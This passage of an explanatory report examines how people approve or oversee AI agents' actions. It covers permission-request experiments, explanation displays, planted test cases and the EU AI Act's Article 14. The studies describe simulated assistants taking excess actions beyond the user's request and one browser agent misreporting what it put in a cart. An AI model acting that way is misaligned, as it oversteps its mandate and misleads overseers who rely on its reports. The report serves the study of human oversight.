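The most obvious remedy is to ask for approval less often. In an experiment with 113 people who did not work in software, Yan compared two ways of doing this against requiring approval for every action. Each participant supervised the same simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

| How the assistant got permission | Requests per person | Excess actions blocked | Total time spent |
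|---|---|---|---|
| The user approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| A model approved safe-looking actions and passed on the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| The user wrote standing rules in advance | 10.9 | About 40% | 129 seconds |

The model passed all seven excess actions to the user, so people in the second row had eight fewer harmless requests to distract them. They also spent about 12 seconds on each request instead of eight, but they blocked no more of the excess actions than people who saw every request. Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, so the result doesn't show whether cutting hundreds of requests to a handful would help. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reports whether users judge the few remaining requests more carefully.

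The standing rules did worst. Users could tell the assistant to always allow, refuse or ask about each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excess actions the assistant asked about. Yan recruited some of this group later than the others, so the comparison is not fully random, but the 20-percentage-point gap from approving every action is large.

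Hossain and colleagues tried to improve approval requests rather than reduce their number. A request to send a file to an auditor looks harmless if it shows only the file's name and the recipient. The reviewer also needs to know that the user told the assistant to send only summary totals, and that the assistant built the file from complete invoices. The researchers compared four versions of the request, with 20 people using each.

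| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

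Participants clearly made better decisions when they had more information. The benefit of organising that information is less certain, because the adjusted difference between the last two rows ranges from almost 20 points better to almost 4 points worse. Better requests also took about twice as long to answer as the short description. At 100 requests a day, the time would rise from 27 minutes to 55, and people with work to finish may not keep that up. Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, which gave participants a good reason to read each one.

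Explanations have a mixed record. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that operates a web browser and lists each step it takes. In an early test, one participant read that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart held only two. The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who used it found errors faster but were hardly more accurate overall, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. The size of these effects is uncertain with so few participants, but the rise in misplaced confidence suggests that explanations should not be judged by how reassuring people find them.

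Planted test cases are standard in airport security, where software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images and tells screeners afterwards whether they spotted them. In a 2007 laboratory study, Wolfe and colleagues found that short practice periods with frequent targets and full feedback helped people stay alert when targets became rare again. Anthropic planted one dangerous command per session to measure attention rather than improve it. Developers could use such tests for both purposes, but people would then have even more requests to answer.

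Rotating reviewers would help if the main problem were tiredness, but Anthropic's figures suggest the benefit would be limited. Testers who saw the dangerous command early refused it only 17% of the time, so even if every reviewer had started fresh, they would have approved it about five times in six.

*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests a more promising approach, which is to request approval only for actions that nobody can reverse. Users would then spend a little time undoing reversible mistakes, and the remaining requests would more often deserve attention. None of these experiments tested this approach, which also relies on a model or a rule to recognise irreversible actions.

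### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight measures must suit the system's risk, autonomy and setting. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, spot signs of malfunction, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it. For most systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

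Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. These are systems used for listed purposes, including hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement, and AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. An ordinary coding assistant or customer-service chatbot normally belongs to neither group. In July 2026, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the article's start to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

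Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action. Resilient Cyber reports that Anthropic has argued against rules that would require this, and Anthropic's own figures on approval support its position. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues for keeping people involved while an agent works, because tests before release cannot cover everything an agent might do and a review of its output misses some errors. The two positions are compatible if people watch for consequential actions and have time to examine them.

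The article also sets no minimum share of failures that overseers must catch. A provider can document a stop button and a training course without knowing whether overseers would notice a dangerous action. Random checks would show how many failures overseers had let through, and planted cases would show how well they detect failures too rare to appear in a random sample.
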